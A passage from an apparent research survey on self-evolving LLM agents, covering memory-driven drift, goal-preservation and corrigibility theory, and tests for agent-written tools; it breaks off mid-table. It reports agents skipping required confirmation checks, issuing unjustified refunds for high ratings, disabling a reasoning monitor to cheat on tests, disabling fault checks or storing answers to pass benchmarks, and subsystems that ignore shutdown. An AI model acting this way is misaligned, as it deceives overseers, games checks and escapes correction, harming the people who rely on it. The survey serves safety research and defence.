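Other cases don't fit this explanation as well. Liang and colleagues also had users tell an agent, during minor chores, to stop asking for confirmation. Let S(H) be the situations that this permission reasonably covers, and S(m) the situations that the agent's note covers. Suppose that the agent later skips a check in a situation x outside S(H). Then

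x in S(m): the agent wrote the note too broadly

x not in S(m): the agent stretched a note that was sound

A note lacks context only when it is too broad. On high-stakes everyday tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the required check in 0.4% of runs with no memory, 34% with the transcript and 79% with its notes. The transcript left nothing out, so the rise to 34% must come from how the model reads its memories. The effect varies a lot between models, and the notes raised Claude Fable 5's rate only to about 5%.

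Agents can appear less safe partly because they have become more capable. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks in which stored experience had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had been safe before only because its commands didn't work. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, skills chosen at random left the rate of unsafe actions about the same as with no skills, while skills that suited the task raised it by roughly ten percentage points. Suitable instructions make an agent better at carrying out requests, including those it should refuse.

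Much of what goes wrong with tools is probably ordinary error. Human programmers also make mistakes like the insecure archive tool and the optional redaction. Self-evolution can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that new memories can displace useful old ones or compete with them. In SEABench, Kimi K2.5's task completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points after it changed its tools, which were of little use outside the jobs it had made them for.

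The cases most likely to show a changed goal involve priorities and rewards. When users told Liang's agents to prioritise speed on one particular chore, the agents usually recorded this as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to that chore. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped checks in more than half of the high-stakes tasks that called for confirmation. The written goal had clearly changed, but the agent may just have formed a habit of not checking, rather than pursuing speed. To help settle this, researchers could make skipping the check lead to a slow manual review and tell the agent about it. An agent that pursued speed would then start checking again.

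The refund agent may have come to pursue high ratings, or it may only have learned to say yes. Shao and colleagues tested a remedy that gives some indication of how deep such changes go. They added a one-sentence instruction telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. In the histories that rewarded shortcuts, harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. The instruction restored part of the original behaviour, so the model's earlier tendencies were evidently still there, though the memories still outweighed them much of the time.

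### An experiment that could tell them apart

SEABench attributes failures to self-evolution as a whole. Das and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a failure to a particular file would require comparing the evolved agent with one that differs only in that file. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports a coarser test, in which unsafe answers became much rarer when the whole evolved memory was removed at once.

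The refund agent would make a good test case. Researchers could copy it just after its behaviour changed, delete only the record of the highly rated refund and run it again. If the unjustified refunds stopped, that record was responsible. They could then restore the record and test what it had done to the agent:

1. *Add the missing context.* Attach a note to the record saying that the refund broke company policy. If the refunds stop, the agent lacked context.
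2. *Change what earns a high rating.* For several rounds, give high ratings for following the policy and low ones for unjustified refunds. An agent that pursues ratings should switch, while one with a fixed habit should carry on.
3. *Block refunds.* Remove the refund tool but leave the agent able to issue vouchers. If it starts handing out vouchers without good reason, then giving customers money has become a goal in its own right, or a means to ratings if it also switched in the second test.

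If the agent had instead made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading the refund policy or using a tool that worked out eligibility wrongly, correcting the policy text or the tool would be enough to fix it, even with the record of the rating still in place.

Any mention of policy in the first test's added note might make the agent more careful, so a control group should get a note of the same length about something irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they replaced stored experience with longer instructions. The success rate of harmful requests to GPT-4o in a web browser fell from 51% to 38%, almost exactly its level before the agent had any experience. Each version also needs many runs, because the same agent can behave differently on the same task.

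The results could well be mixed. When given the missing context, the agent might stop giving refunds in seven runs out of ten but keep giving them in the other three to raise its ratings. In that case, better notes would prevent most of the harm, but the firm would also have to stop showing the agent its ratings.

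## Whether a goal-directed agent would preserve its goal as it builds tools

The agents in these experiments rewrote their rules and notes with little sign of concern for what they might pursue afterwards. According to an older theoretical argument, however, an agent with a goal will try to protect it, at least if it plans well, because a later version of itself with a different goal won't achieve the original one.

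In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) made this argument for AI systems of any design. He counts goal protection among several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless something counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explains that a change to an agent's own software affects everything it does from then on, so a better algorithm helps it permanently, while a change that subtly alters its goal does lasting damage, as judged by the present goal. If an arsonist talks a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books, the agent will work against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this will want to improve itself, but will examine each improvement carefully first.

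Omohundro allows for some odd exceptions. For instance, an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems and found conditions under which it fails. Their agent has a utility function and a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, it acts on the world and can choose the policy or utility function to use from the next step on. Saving the price-ranking script changes the policy. Replacing "secure reliable supplies" with "minimise cost" is closer to changing the utility function, and the policy then changes to fit it.

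In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to "return 1", the highest possible score whatever happens. Suppose the purchasing agent finds a similar bug with ten orders left to place. Its utility for each order is the share of parts that arrive on time. If it keeps this goal, it expects a share of 0.9 per order, or 9 in total. If it switches, it will then have no reason to prefer punctual suppliers, and the share will fall to 0.4 per order, or 4 in total.

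Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they predict their future actions and how they score the results:

| Agent | Assumes its future actions follow | Scores the results with | Keep the goal | Switch to "return 1" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its present policy | its future utility function | 9 | 10 | switches |
| Ignorant | its present policy | its present utility function | 9 | 9 | indifferent |
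| Realistic | its future policy | its present utility function | 9 | 4 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent switches because it counts the ten perfect scores that its later self will award. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal but doesn't account for how the switch will change its behaviour, so both options look equal to it and it might switch by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably refuses, because it judges the future by its present utility function and also predicts what its changed self will do.

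Everitt and colleagues prove that every later policy a realistic agent adopts will be as good as its first, judged by its original utility function. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an earlier result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem applies to the price-ranking script too. Suppose the agent sees a 2% chance that the cheapest supplier will become unreliable, which would lower its utility by 3 points if the script didn't detect it. The expected loss is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. If checking deliveries doesn't lower utility, a realistic agent will never adopt a script that leaves out the check. But if the checks would delay orders enough to lower utility by more than 0.06, the same agent will adopt the script without them. Its goal will be unchanged, and the late parts in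 the seventh month will be bad luck.

### How far language-model agents are from the theory

The theorem requires an explicit utility function, but the purchasing agent has only a written instruction and the dispositions that training gave its model. The instruction doesn't specify how many late parts a 5% saving is worth, and the model may weigh cost against lateness differently from one day to the next. Omohundro expects advanced systems to remove such inconsistencies because they waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a fee for each switch and end up with its original supplier.

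*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this view, arguing that values are too complex and too implicit for any utility function to capture. It also argues that AI systems don't value survival, because they lack living things' drive to maintain themselves. This second argument doesn't answer Omohundro's, in which a chess robot resists being unplugged only because it can't win games while unplugged.

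Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that arguments of this kind also assume the agent can rank all outcomes consistently and maximises expected utility. One prominent proposal for building agents that accept shutdown is to give them incomplete rankings, so that the argument does not apply to them. Clark also discusses a critique by the philosopher Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. One such bias is towards preserving its desires, but Gallow would not give better than even odds that an agent acts to ensure its own survival.

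The larger gap between current agents and the theory is in planning. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each change will affect its later behaviour. Evidently, Grok 4.3 didn't foresee the consequences of its rule about insurance numbers, and Liang's agents didn't foresee those of their notes about speed. In this respect, current agents most resemble the ignorant agent, which damages its goal without noticing.

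Language models can still protect a goal when the prompt spells out the threat. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) gave three models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt also mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Some may have taken the mention as permission. Even so, disabling a monitor described in the prompt takes much less foresight than working out what a saved note will do in seven months. Better planning should make agents more careful with their own notes but also better at resisting people.

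### Tools that optimise

Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop a capable system from improving itself. If the system couldn't change its own code, it might build other agents to do the work, or add a layer of software on top and change that layer instead. A harness around a frozen model is such a layer, except that engineers built it on purpose.

Some of the tools in that layer may pursue targets of their own, as the delivery tally did in the causal tests. Suppose the purchasing agent sets up a helper to maximise the share of orders that arrive by the promised date, and lets it negotiate those dates. The helper discovers that a supplier who promises delivery in 60 days is almost never late. The punctuality figure rises from 90% to 99% while the factory waits for parts. The system as a whole now pursues a worse goal, even though the purchasing agent's own goal is unchanged.

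A realistic agent, which plans perfectly, would foresee this and set a different target. But an agent usually builds an optimising tool because it can't work out the best choices itself, so it will also struggle to predict the tool's choices. So perfect planning is least plausible for the tools where the agent most needs it. If the helper can also plan, Omohundro's argument applies to it too. Unlike a simple tally, which has no model of being replaced, such a helper has a reason to resist when the purchasing agent tries to correct its target.

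Tools can also change what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues assume that observations don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. If the purchasing agent is the model alone, the price-ranking script breaks this assumption, because it keeps the delivery records from the model. If the script is part of the agent, the assumption can still hold, since the records still arrive and the agent's new policy is to ignore them. Either way, the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. An agent could keep its utility function and write a tool that marks every delivery as on time.

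### Making shutdown reach every tool

People who want to stop an agent need its tools to stop too. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) includes this in its definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new subsystems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible as well.

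They then study a method called *utility indifference*, which is meant to remove any reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. The agent has a normal utility function U_N and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down properly. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f, chosen so that it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button:

f(action) = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses

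This fails for subsystems. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery. Suppose version A ignores the shutdown button and is worth 100 under U_N. Version B obeys the button, takes slightly longer to write and is worth 99. If somebody presses the button, A scores −1,000 under U_S and B scores 0. The corrections are then

f(A) = 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100

f(B) = 99 − 0 = 99

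After a press, A is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and B is worth 0 + 99 = 99. The agent chooses A however dangerous the machinery is, because the correction fully offsets the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make its subsystems obey.

Designers also can't simply tell an agent to preserve its ability to shut down above all else, since it might then use all its resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should be willing to give up to preserve that ability.

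Hudson proposes a different construction. It gives the agent a free way to refuse updates to its goal, then rewards it for not using it:

reward for an action = its value under the original goal if the agent refused updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

Suppose an agent can walk straight to its target and risk a shutdown request on the way, or take a detour first to disable such requests. Under the original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 4 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9 either way. If a bonus makes accepting requests worth 0.1 more than refusing them, the direct route with requests accepted is worth 10.1 and the detour at most 9.1. The agent therefore walks straight to the target and stops if asked. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action and doesn't plan for later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal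 for the future.

Hudson calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. To achieve this, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates, and subtracts a large penalty for any action that would create an agent without this property. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and that the agent loses no performance until somebody requests an update, where performance is measured by the goal with the penalty included.

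The proofs assume that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the agent loses nothing by refusing an update. The performance result also assumes that the same action leads to the same events whichever goal the agent holds. The recursive version also needs a complete list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. Hudson leaves the general definition of these actions open and suggests that, for now, training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could stand in for it. An agent with a frozen model could evade this substitute definition unintentionally. For example, it could write a script that places orders every night and never checks for a stop command. The agent would have trained no network, but the script would keep buying after the firm had shut the model down.

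When Hudson described the transformed goal to the three language models in their prompts, they disabled the monitor 1% of the time, down from 73%. They still tried to cheat in 92% of cases. None of Hudson's experiments tests whether an agent passes its corrigibility on to other agents.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

An agent that tries to keep its goal may still lose track of what the goal means. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function refers to things in its model of the world. The agent then adopts a better model that doesn't contain those things. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what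 its goal now refers to.

de Blanc's approach is to build a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and to score each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

new utility(s) = sum over old states s′ of φ(s′ given s) × old utility(s′)

The map should let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as hoped.

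The example works well partly because the agent can recognise the ends of the corridor. If its goal had been the second position from the left, the same map would have assigned a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one, so the agent would partly value something it had never wanted. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, as they often do when it gains a new tool.

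Suppose the purchasing agent adopts a tool that buys parts through an online marketplace, where each order may come from several warehouses. Its records now list shipments instead of suppliers. "Reliable" might then describe individual shipments, the marketplace as a whole, or a factory that never runs out of parts. A language model handles this better than a fixed formula because it can reread the instruction and choose a sensible meaning. But it may do so without reporting the choice, and if it writes that meaning into a new script, the script will keep applying it.

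### Changes that make an agent harder to teach

An agent may accept a change because it improves some measure of performance, but the same change can also undermine the conditions the agent needs to learn reliably from limited evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the *utility-learning tension*.

Their simplest example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial at each point. A polynomial of higher degree can change sign more often, so it can fit more complicated patterns. Suppose the agent has 20 labelled points and raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score. By degree 19, it can reproduce any labels, including random ones. Each increase looked justified by the score, but a perfect score on those 20 points is no longer a reason to trust the agent's answer on a new one.

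The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all rules that an agent could reach through changes it would accept. They prove that learning is guaranteed, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension for each version of the agent isn't enough, because it might keep rising without bound from one version to the next.

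They see the same pattern in coding agents that keep adding templates, memories and planning steps to pass a visible set of tests. The overgrown harnesses in Xu's early trials look like a mild case of this. But the theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, and an agent without one may still learn well. Large neural networks are extremely flexible by this measure and often generalise anyway. The proof also assumes all the data come from one unchanging source, which isn't true when a supplier starts to deliver late.

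Wang and colleagues' remedy is to accept a change only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a family of limited flexibility, fixed in advance. This also limits the number of changes. For example, if each change must cut the error rate by at least 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes in going from 30% to the best achievable rate of 10%. The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot weaken the rule.

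Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the idea to correction. They call an agent *teachable* if people can still correct it after any changes it is allowed to make to itself. An agent could lose this property without aiming to resist correction, for example if its updates gradually gave less weight to human feedback than to success at the task. They describe this as a hypothesis and haven't shown it in deployed systems. Something similar could happen in the purchasing agent's notes, where hundreds of records of successful cheap orders could outweigh one correction from a manager. In a comparable conflict, two of Menon's trading agents kept to their old goal.

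### Stable goals and open goals

The reasoning that leads an agent to protect its goal from corruption also leads it to resist correction. Suppose the firm wants its agent to avoid suppliers under sanctions, and that this would lower the expected total of punctual deliveries from 9 to 8. A realistic agent scores the new goal with its present utility function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It refused "return 1" on the same basis. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such agents will resist designers' attempts to fix a badly specified goal. They add that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may want to stop learning.

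One possible solution is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Clark notes that such an agent can have a reason to defer to people, provided that they are reasonably rational and its uncertainty is well calibrated. Soares and colleagues think this isn't enough. For example, an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, and is uncertain only about what produces it, would learn which drugs work best but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

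A more promising approach is to distinguish changes by where they come from. The firm wants the agent to keep its goal despite its own careless notes and a supplier's planted instructions, but to let an authorised manager change it. Hudson's definition makes this distinction by covering only updates sent through designated channels. One of Hudson's experiments tests it in a small grid world, where an agent on its way to a target has to pass two tiles that can shut it down. Only one tile is an authorised channel, and it sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. The agent should obey that tile and disable the other. With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of runs, and the other tile never stopped them. Agents trained with each of the four other methods accepted the authorised shutdown in less than 10% of runs.

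For the purchasing agent, the authorised channel could be a controller file that only managers can edit. Every script that can place an order would have to check that file first. The firm would also have to guard access to the file, since Hudson warns that corrigibility makes harmful updates as easy as good ones. If a supplier stole a manager's password and changed the goal, a perfectly corrigible agent would accept the change.

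## How new tools are tested before an agent keeps them

If a firm locks the file that states its agent's goal, the agent may still come to pursue something else, because its improvement loop also includes the test G, which determines which changes are kept. The model writes each proposed harness C*, but over many rounds G determines what the harness contains.

### The acceptance test as a goal

Suppose the purchasing agent's model writes ten versions of a supplier-ranking script, and each version has a 90% chance of checking the delivery records. Versions without the check run faster. If G keeps the fastest version, the agent will stop checking deliveries as soon as one of the ten leaves the check out. The probability of that is

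1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

The model usually writes the test for a new tool. The agent will probably end up with a script that doesn't account for reliability, even though the prompt still specifies reliable supplies.

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat and the process that designs it, taken together, as an agent. The improvement loop resembles that design process. If the firm changed G to reward punctual deliveries, the loop would keep different scripts, even with the same model and prompt. In this sense, a high score on G is a goal of the loop.

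G can only choose among the scripts that the model writes, so a model that never left out the check would be safe from this test. But even if the model left out the check in only 1% of scripts, twenty rounds of ten scripts would produce at least one such script with probability 1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87, and the speed test would keep it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses coding benchmarks to test changes to its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with benchmark scores because such proofs are usually impossible in practice for AI systems. Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent reads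 the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins an archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to produce descendants. On a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, this process raised the success rate from 20% to 50% without changing the underlying model.

The agents could not change the archive or how parents were chosen from it, but that did not protect every check. In one case, an agent scored well by disabling the check for a fault and leaving the fault in place. Zhang and colleagues saw this more often when the agents could read the checking code. An agent gets full marks whether it removes the fault or disables the check, so the score alone can't be used to tell which it did.

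An agent can also beat a test without interfering with it. In May 2026, Henry Pan reported an experiment in which an agent wrote task-specific answers into its own harness. Stored answers raise the score on those tasks but don't help with new ones.

These two tricks need different remedies. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. The agent then can't rewrite the evaluator or fake test records. Locking the evaluator doesn't prevent stored answers, which the firm can detect only with tasks the agent hasn't seen. Neither remedy helps if the test measures the wrong thing or, as with the price-ranking script, covers only months when the cheapest suppliers delivered on time.

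### The Two-Gate rule

An agent usually changes its harness in response to failures, and even a change that really fixes them may break something that used to work. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how large the improvement must be to outweigh this risk.

They score each result from 0 to 1 and measure an agent by its average score over all the tasks that users bring. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. The effect of a change is then

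total gain = L + (1 − Z) × average change on tasks already done well

L, the contribution from failed tasks, equals Z times the average gain on those tasks. A task can belong partly to both groups, since an agent may succeed at it on one run and fail on the next. If the agent fails in three runs out of ten, the task counts as 30% failed and 70% done well.

Now let D be the average size of the change on tasks done well, counting rises and falls alike. If D is at most δ, the worst possibility is that every change was a fall, so

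total gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

With a failure rate of 30% and an allowed change of 0.05, the possible loss is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so L must exceed 0.035. Since 30% of tasks fail, the average gain on a failed task has to exceed 0.035/0.3, or about 0.117. If there are 1,000 tasks and each either succeeds or fails, the agent currently fails 300. The new harness may break up to 35 of the other 700, so it has to fix more than 35 of the 300.

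The firm can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' *Two-Gate rule* therefore accepts a change only if the measured L is at least a threshold τ, the measured D is at most δ, and a safety margin remains after allowing for error:

τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D) > 0

Here Z is the measured failure rate, and e_L, e_Z and e_D are the largest errors the firm expects in L, Z and D. If these are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the deductions come to 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.06 = 0.0532. The harness then has to fix about 53 tasks in 1,000 instead of 35, because the measurements are imprecise.

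Cai and colleagues prove that the rule rarely accepts a change whose true gain is smaller than this margin, and they give an upper limit on the chance of this mistake in each round. The guaranteed gains add up over the rounds, but so do the chances of a mistake. If the limit is 1% per round, the chance of at least one mistake in ten rounds could be as high as 10%. The proof also assumes that the test tasks represent users' future work and that this work stays the same. The second assumption fails for the purchasing agent in the seventh month. The paper includes an extension for changing tasks that subtracts a penalty for the amount of change, but the firm would have to know that amount.

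The rule becomes too strict as an agent improves. Suppose the purchasing agent fails at only 2% of its tasks. Fixing every failure would contribute at most 0.02, but with δ still at 0.05, the rule requires more than 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. It would reject even a perfect repair that broke nothing. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, which subtracts only the losses measured for the change being tested, plus an allowance for error. A repair that breaks nothing can then pass if its gain is larger than the measurement error. But small gains need precise measurements, and in the worst case, the minimum number of test runs doubles each time the agent's distance from a perfect score halves.

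A cautious test can also reject good changes well before that point. In an experiment on data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues had a frozen model propose 288 changes to its harness, 96 with each of three methods. The target was an L of at least 0.05 and a D of at most 0.50. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on the method, though the margins of error were wide. The acceptance test, which used confidence bounds from 48 tasks in each setting, passed two proposals.

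One of the rejected changes had a measured L of 0.146, almost three times the target, but with so few tasks the true value could have been as low as 0.038. Later runs supported the view that it contributed at least 0.055. A firm with a small test set should therefore expect to reject many useful tools. That is usually better than keeping harmful ones, but a firm that sees its agent stop improving may be tempted to loosen the rule when it needs more test tasks instead.

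### Rare breaches

The Two-Gate rule protects average performance, so a serious but rare fault can pass. Suppose a new purchasing script fixes 60 failed orders in every 1,000 but no longer checks suppliers against a sanctions list. In one order out of 1,000, the firm now buys from a sanctioned company. Even if the test scores that order as a complete failure, only one of the 700 orders that the agent used to handle well has got worse, so D is about 0.0014. The script passes because D is below the limit of 0.05 and the gain of 0.06 exceeds the required 0.0532.

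Cai and colleagues calculate that a limit on average change gives small groups of tasks little protection. If the limit is δ and a group makes up a share w of the tasks the agent does well, the average change within that group can be as large as δ/w. With δ at 0.05, performance on a quarter of the tasks can fall by 0.2. On a group that makes up 5% or less, the agent could go from always succeeding to always failing.

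One remedy in the paper is to limit the average change among the worst-affected tasks. If the firm applies the limit to the worst 5%, it protects every group that makes up at least 5% of tasks. To protect a group that makes up one task in 1,000, it has to apply the limit to the worst 0.1%, which can take up to about 1,000 times as much data as measuring an ordinary average. If one order in 1,000 involves a sanctioned supplier, for example, a random test set of 200 orders has an 82% chance of containing none.

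More data won't help if the score doesn't account for the breach. A test that scores only price and punctuality gives full marks to a cheap, punctual order from a sanctioned company. Cai and colleagues also consider scores that differ from what people really value. If the difference is never more than ε on any result, a guaranteed gain of 0.06 in the score means a gain of at least 0.06 − 2ε in real value. For the sanctions breach, ε could be as large as 1, which would make the guarantee useless.

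A separate safety gate would keep such breaches out of the average:

keep C* only if it passes the performance test and commits no listed breach in the safety tests

Under this rule, no gain in speed can make up for an illegal order. The firm also doesn't have to wait for rare cases, because it can write 300 test orders in which the cheapest supplier is under sanctions. A script that bought from the sanctioned supplier in 1% of such cases would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests.

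The gate should use a fixed safety limit, not just require each version to be about as safe as the last. If each round could add one breach per 1,000 orders, twenty rounds could add twenty per 1,000. Some evidence suggests that agents need such a gate. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues selected skills only for their usefulness on harmless tasks, the agents took unsafe actions more often.

A safety gate can only test for breaches that somebody thought to list. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning as it works could catch some unlisted breaches, but the one built for SEABench was least effective on faults in tools.

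### Regression tests

Software engineers use *regression tests* to check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. Self-Harness, a system in which a model repairs its own harness, includes a test of this kind. As Cai and colleagues describe it, a change must raise the overall score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lower it on neither. The agent develops its changes on one set, and the other is held out. Shah and Kathrotia describe a slightly stricter version, in which the score must rise on the development set.

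Either version would accept stored answers, because they raise the development score without changing the held-out score. The Two-Gate rule would reject them if the firm measured both gates on fresh tasks, where stored answers produce no gain.

An overall score can also hide the loss of some abilities when the agent gains others. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70 of 100 held-out tasks, and a new harness fixes five of its failures but breaks five of its successes. The total is still 70, so the change passes if the development score has risen. Under the Two-Gate rule, D would be 5/70, or about 0.07, which is above the limit of 0.05. Another system, HarnessX, checks for losses on tasks the agent had already solved, so it would also detect the five new failures.

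A useless change can also pass by chance. If a change has no effect and luck moves the two scores up or down independently, both will rise about a quarter of the time. A loop that tries many useless changes will therefore keep some of them, and each adds code that later changes have to work around. The Two-Gate rule's allowance for error is meant to prevent changes from passing by luck.

A test can also miss a new tool because no task makes the agent use it. If the purchasing agent adds a routine for emergency orders and the test includes no emergencies, the routine can't lower any score. Shah and Kathrotia's acceptance gate therefore also requires the changed code to run during the test. Running the routine would expose a crash, but it wouldn't show that the routine behaves well in every emergency.

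Human engineers have similar trouble. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of releases of human-maintained harnesses, in which changes often brought no improvement or made the agent worse at earlier tasks. A self-evolving agent may make such mistakes faster, with fewer people looking at each change.

### User approval and rollback

MOSS rewrites the source code of agents that people already use, including agents built on OpenClaw, the software that ran MJ Rathbun. According to Cai and colleagues, MOSS tests each change on failures from real use and asks the user for approval before installing it. If the updated system then fails its health checks, MOSS can restore the old version.

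Approval is valuable because a person may notice a problem that no test covers. A buyer who knows the parts trade might ask what the price-ranking script does when a supplier is late. But a user who sees only that the new script fixed last week's failures has little reason to refuse it, and someone who approves twenty changes a day will probably stop reading them closely. Showing the user a prediction of what each change will do can help. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the system records which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, then compares these predictions with the results. A wrong prediction suggests that the agent didn't understand its own change.

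Rollback helps only after a fault is detected. Health checks typically test whether software starts and responds, so the price-ranking script would pass. Restoring the old code also doesn't cancel orders the new code has already placed.

### Rules that a program must satisfy

A more formal approach comes from operating systems. Linux includes a facility called eBPF, which lets people load small programs into the system's core after an automatic checker has established that they are safe to run. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, apply this idea to agents. Their harness, ext, lets an agent write policies for its own execution, such as one that determines when the harness condenses the record of a long task. A verifier must prove that a policy satisfies specified rules before ext loads it.

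Wang and Akella illustrate the benefit by having Claude Opus 5.5 build a social-network server with a limit on prompt length. They compare ext with the standard version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the timing of the condensing determines whether the build finishes. They ran each set-up once, so the comparison is only an illustration. It also measures how useful the policies are, not how many faults the verifier catches.

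The main safety advantage of a proof over a test is that it covers every case to which a rule applies, not just the cases in a sample. If a verifier could prove that a script never sends an order without first consulting the sanctions list, the guarantee would also hold for the one order in 1,000 that a sample might miss. Proving this is far more modest than meeting Schmidhuber's requirement to prove that a change is beneficial, and therefore more practical. But someone has to write the rule, and it has to concern what the program does. Consulting the list before ordering is a plausible rule, but choosing suppliers who will deliver on time is not, because the result depends on the suppliers. A policy can also satisfy all its rules and still be bad, for example if it condenses the record at permitted times but removes the manager's latest correction.

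*L3M* (2026) describes another harness that checks agent-written programs when it loads them. It checks a program's form before processing it further, because that processing can run code whose effects a later rejection couldn't undo. Ordinary testing carries the same risk, because a test has to run a tool to find out whether it is dangerous. The harness also offers a new program to the model only if the agent already holds the permissions that the program needs. This prevents an agent from gaining new permissions by writing a tool, but new scripts can still inherit any excessive permissions the agent already has.

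### Audits of new tools

When a rule is hard to state precisely, another model can inspect the tool's code. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that writes *guardrail tools*, programs that check whether an agent's actions are safe. EVOLVE saves these tools and combines them with new ones when similar risks come up. A separate auditing agent inspects each tool before it is used, and the system repairs the ones that fail.

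The audit was necessary even though the tools were built solely for safety. On average, more than 20% of the new tools written by two of the models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, contained security flaws. For one combination of model and subject, half of the tools were flawed. Auditing reduced the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.89% to 1.87% for GPT-4o's finance tools.

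These figures come from a language model that looked for ten common types of software flaw. The auditor is also a language model, so the two may overlook the same flaws, and the true share of flawed tools after auditing could be higher. Even a share of 8.20% would leave about eight flawed tools in a library of 100. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the system reused existing tools at an average rate of over 50%, so one flawed tool could affect many later decisions. The audit also looks for insecure code, so it could miss a secure tool that promotes the wrong outcome.

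### Three faulty scripts

The table shows how these safeguards differ on three faulty scripts that the purchasing agent might write. The first ranks suppliers by price, and the firm tests it while every supplier is punctual. The second buys from a sanctioned company about once in 1,000 orders. The third contains stored answers to the development tasks.

| Safeguard | Ranks by price alone | Rarely breaks sanctions | Stores answers |
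|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness's regression test | Accepts | Probably accepts | Accepts |
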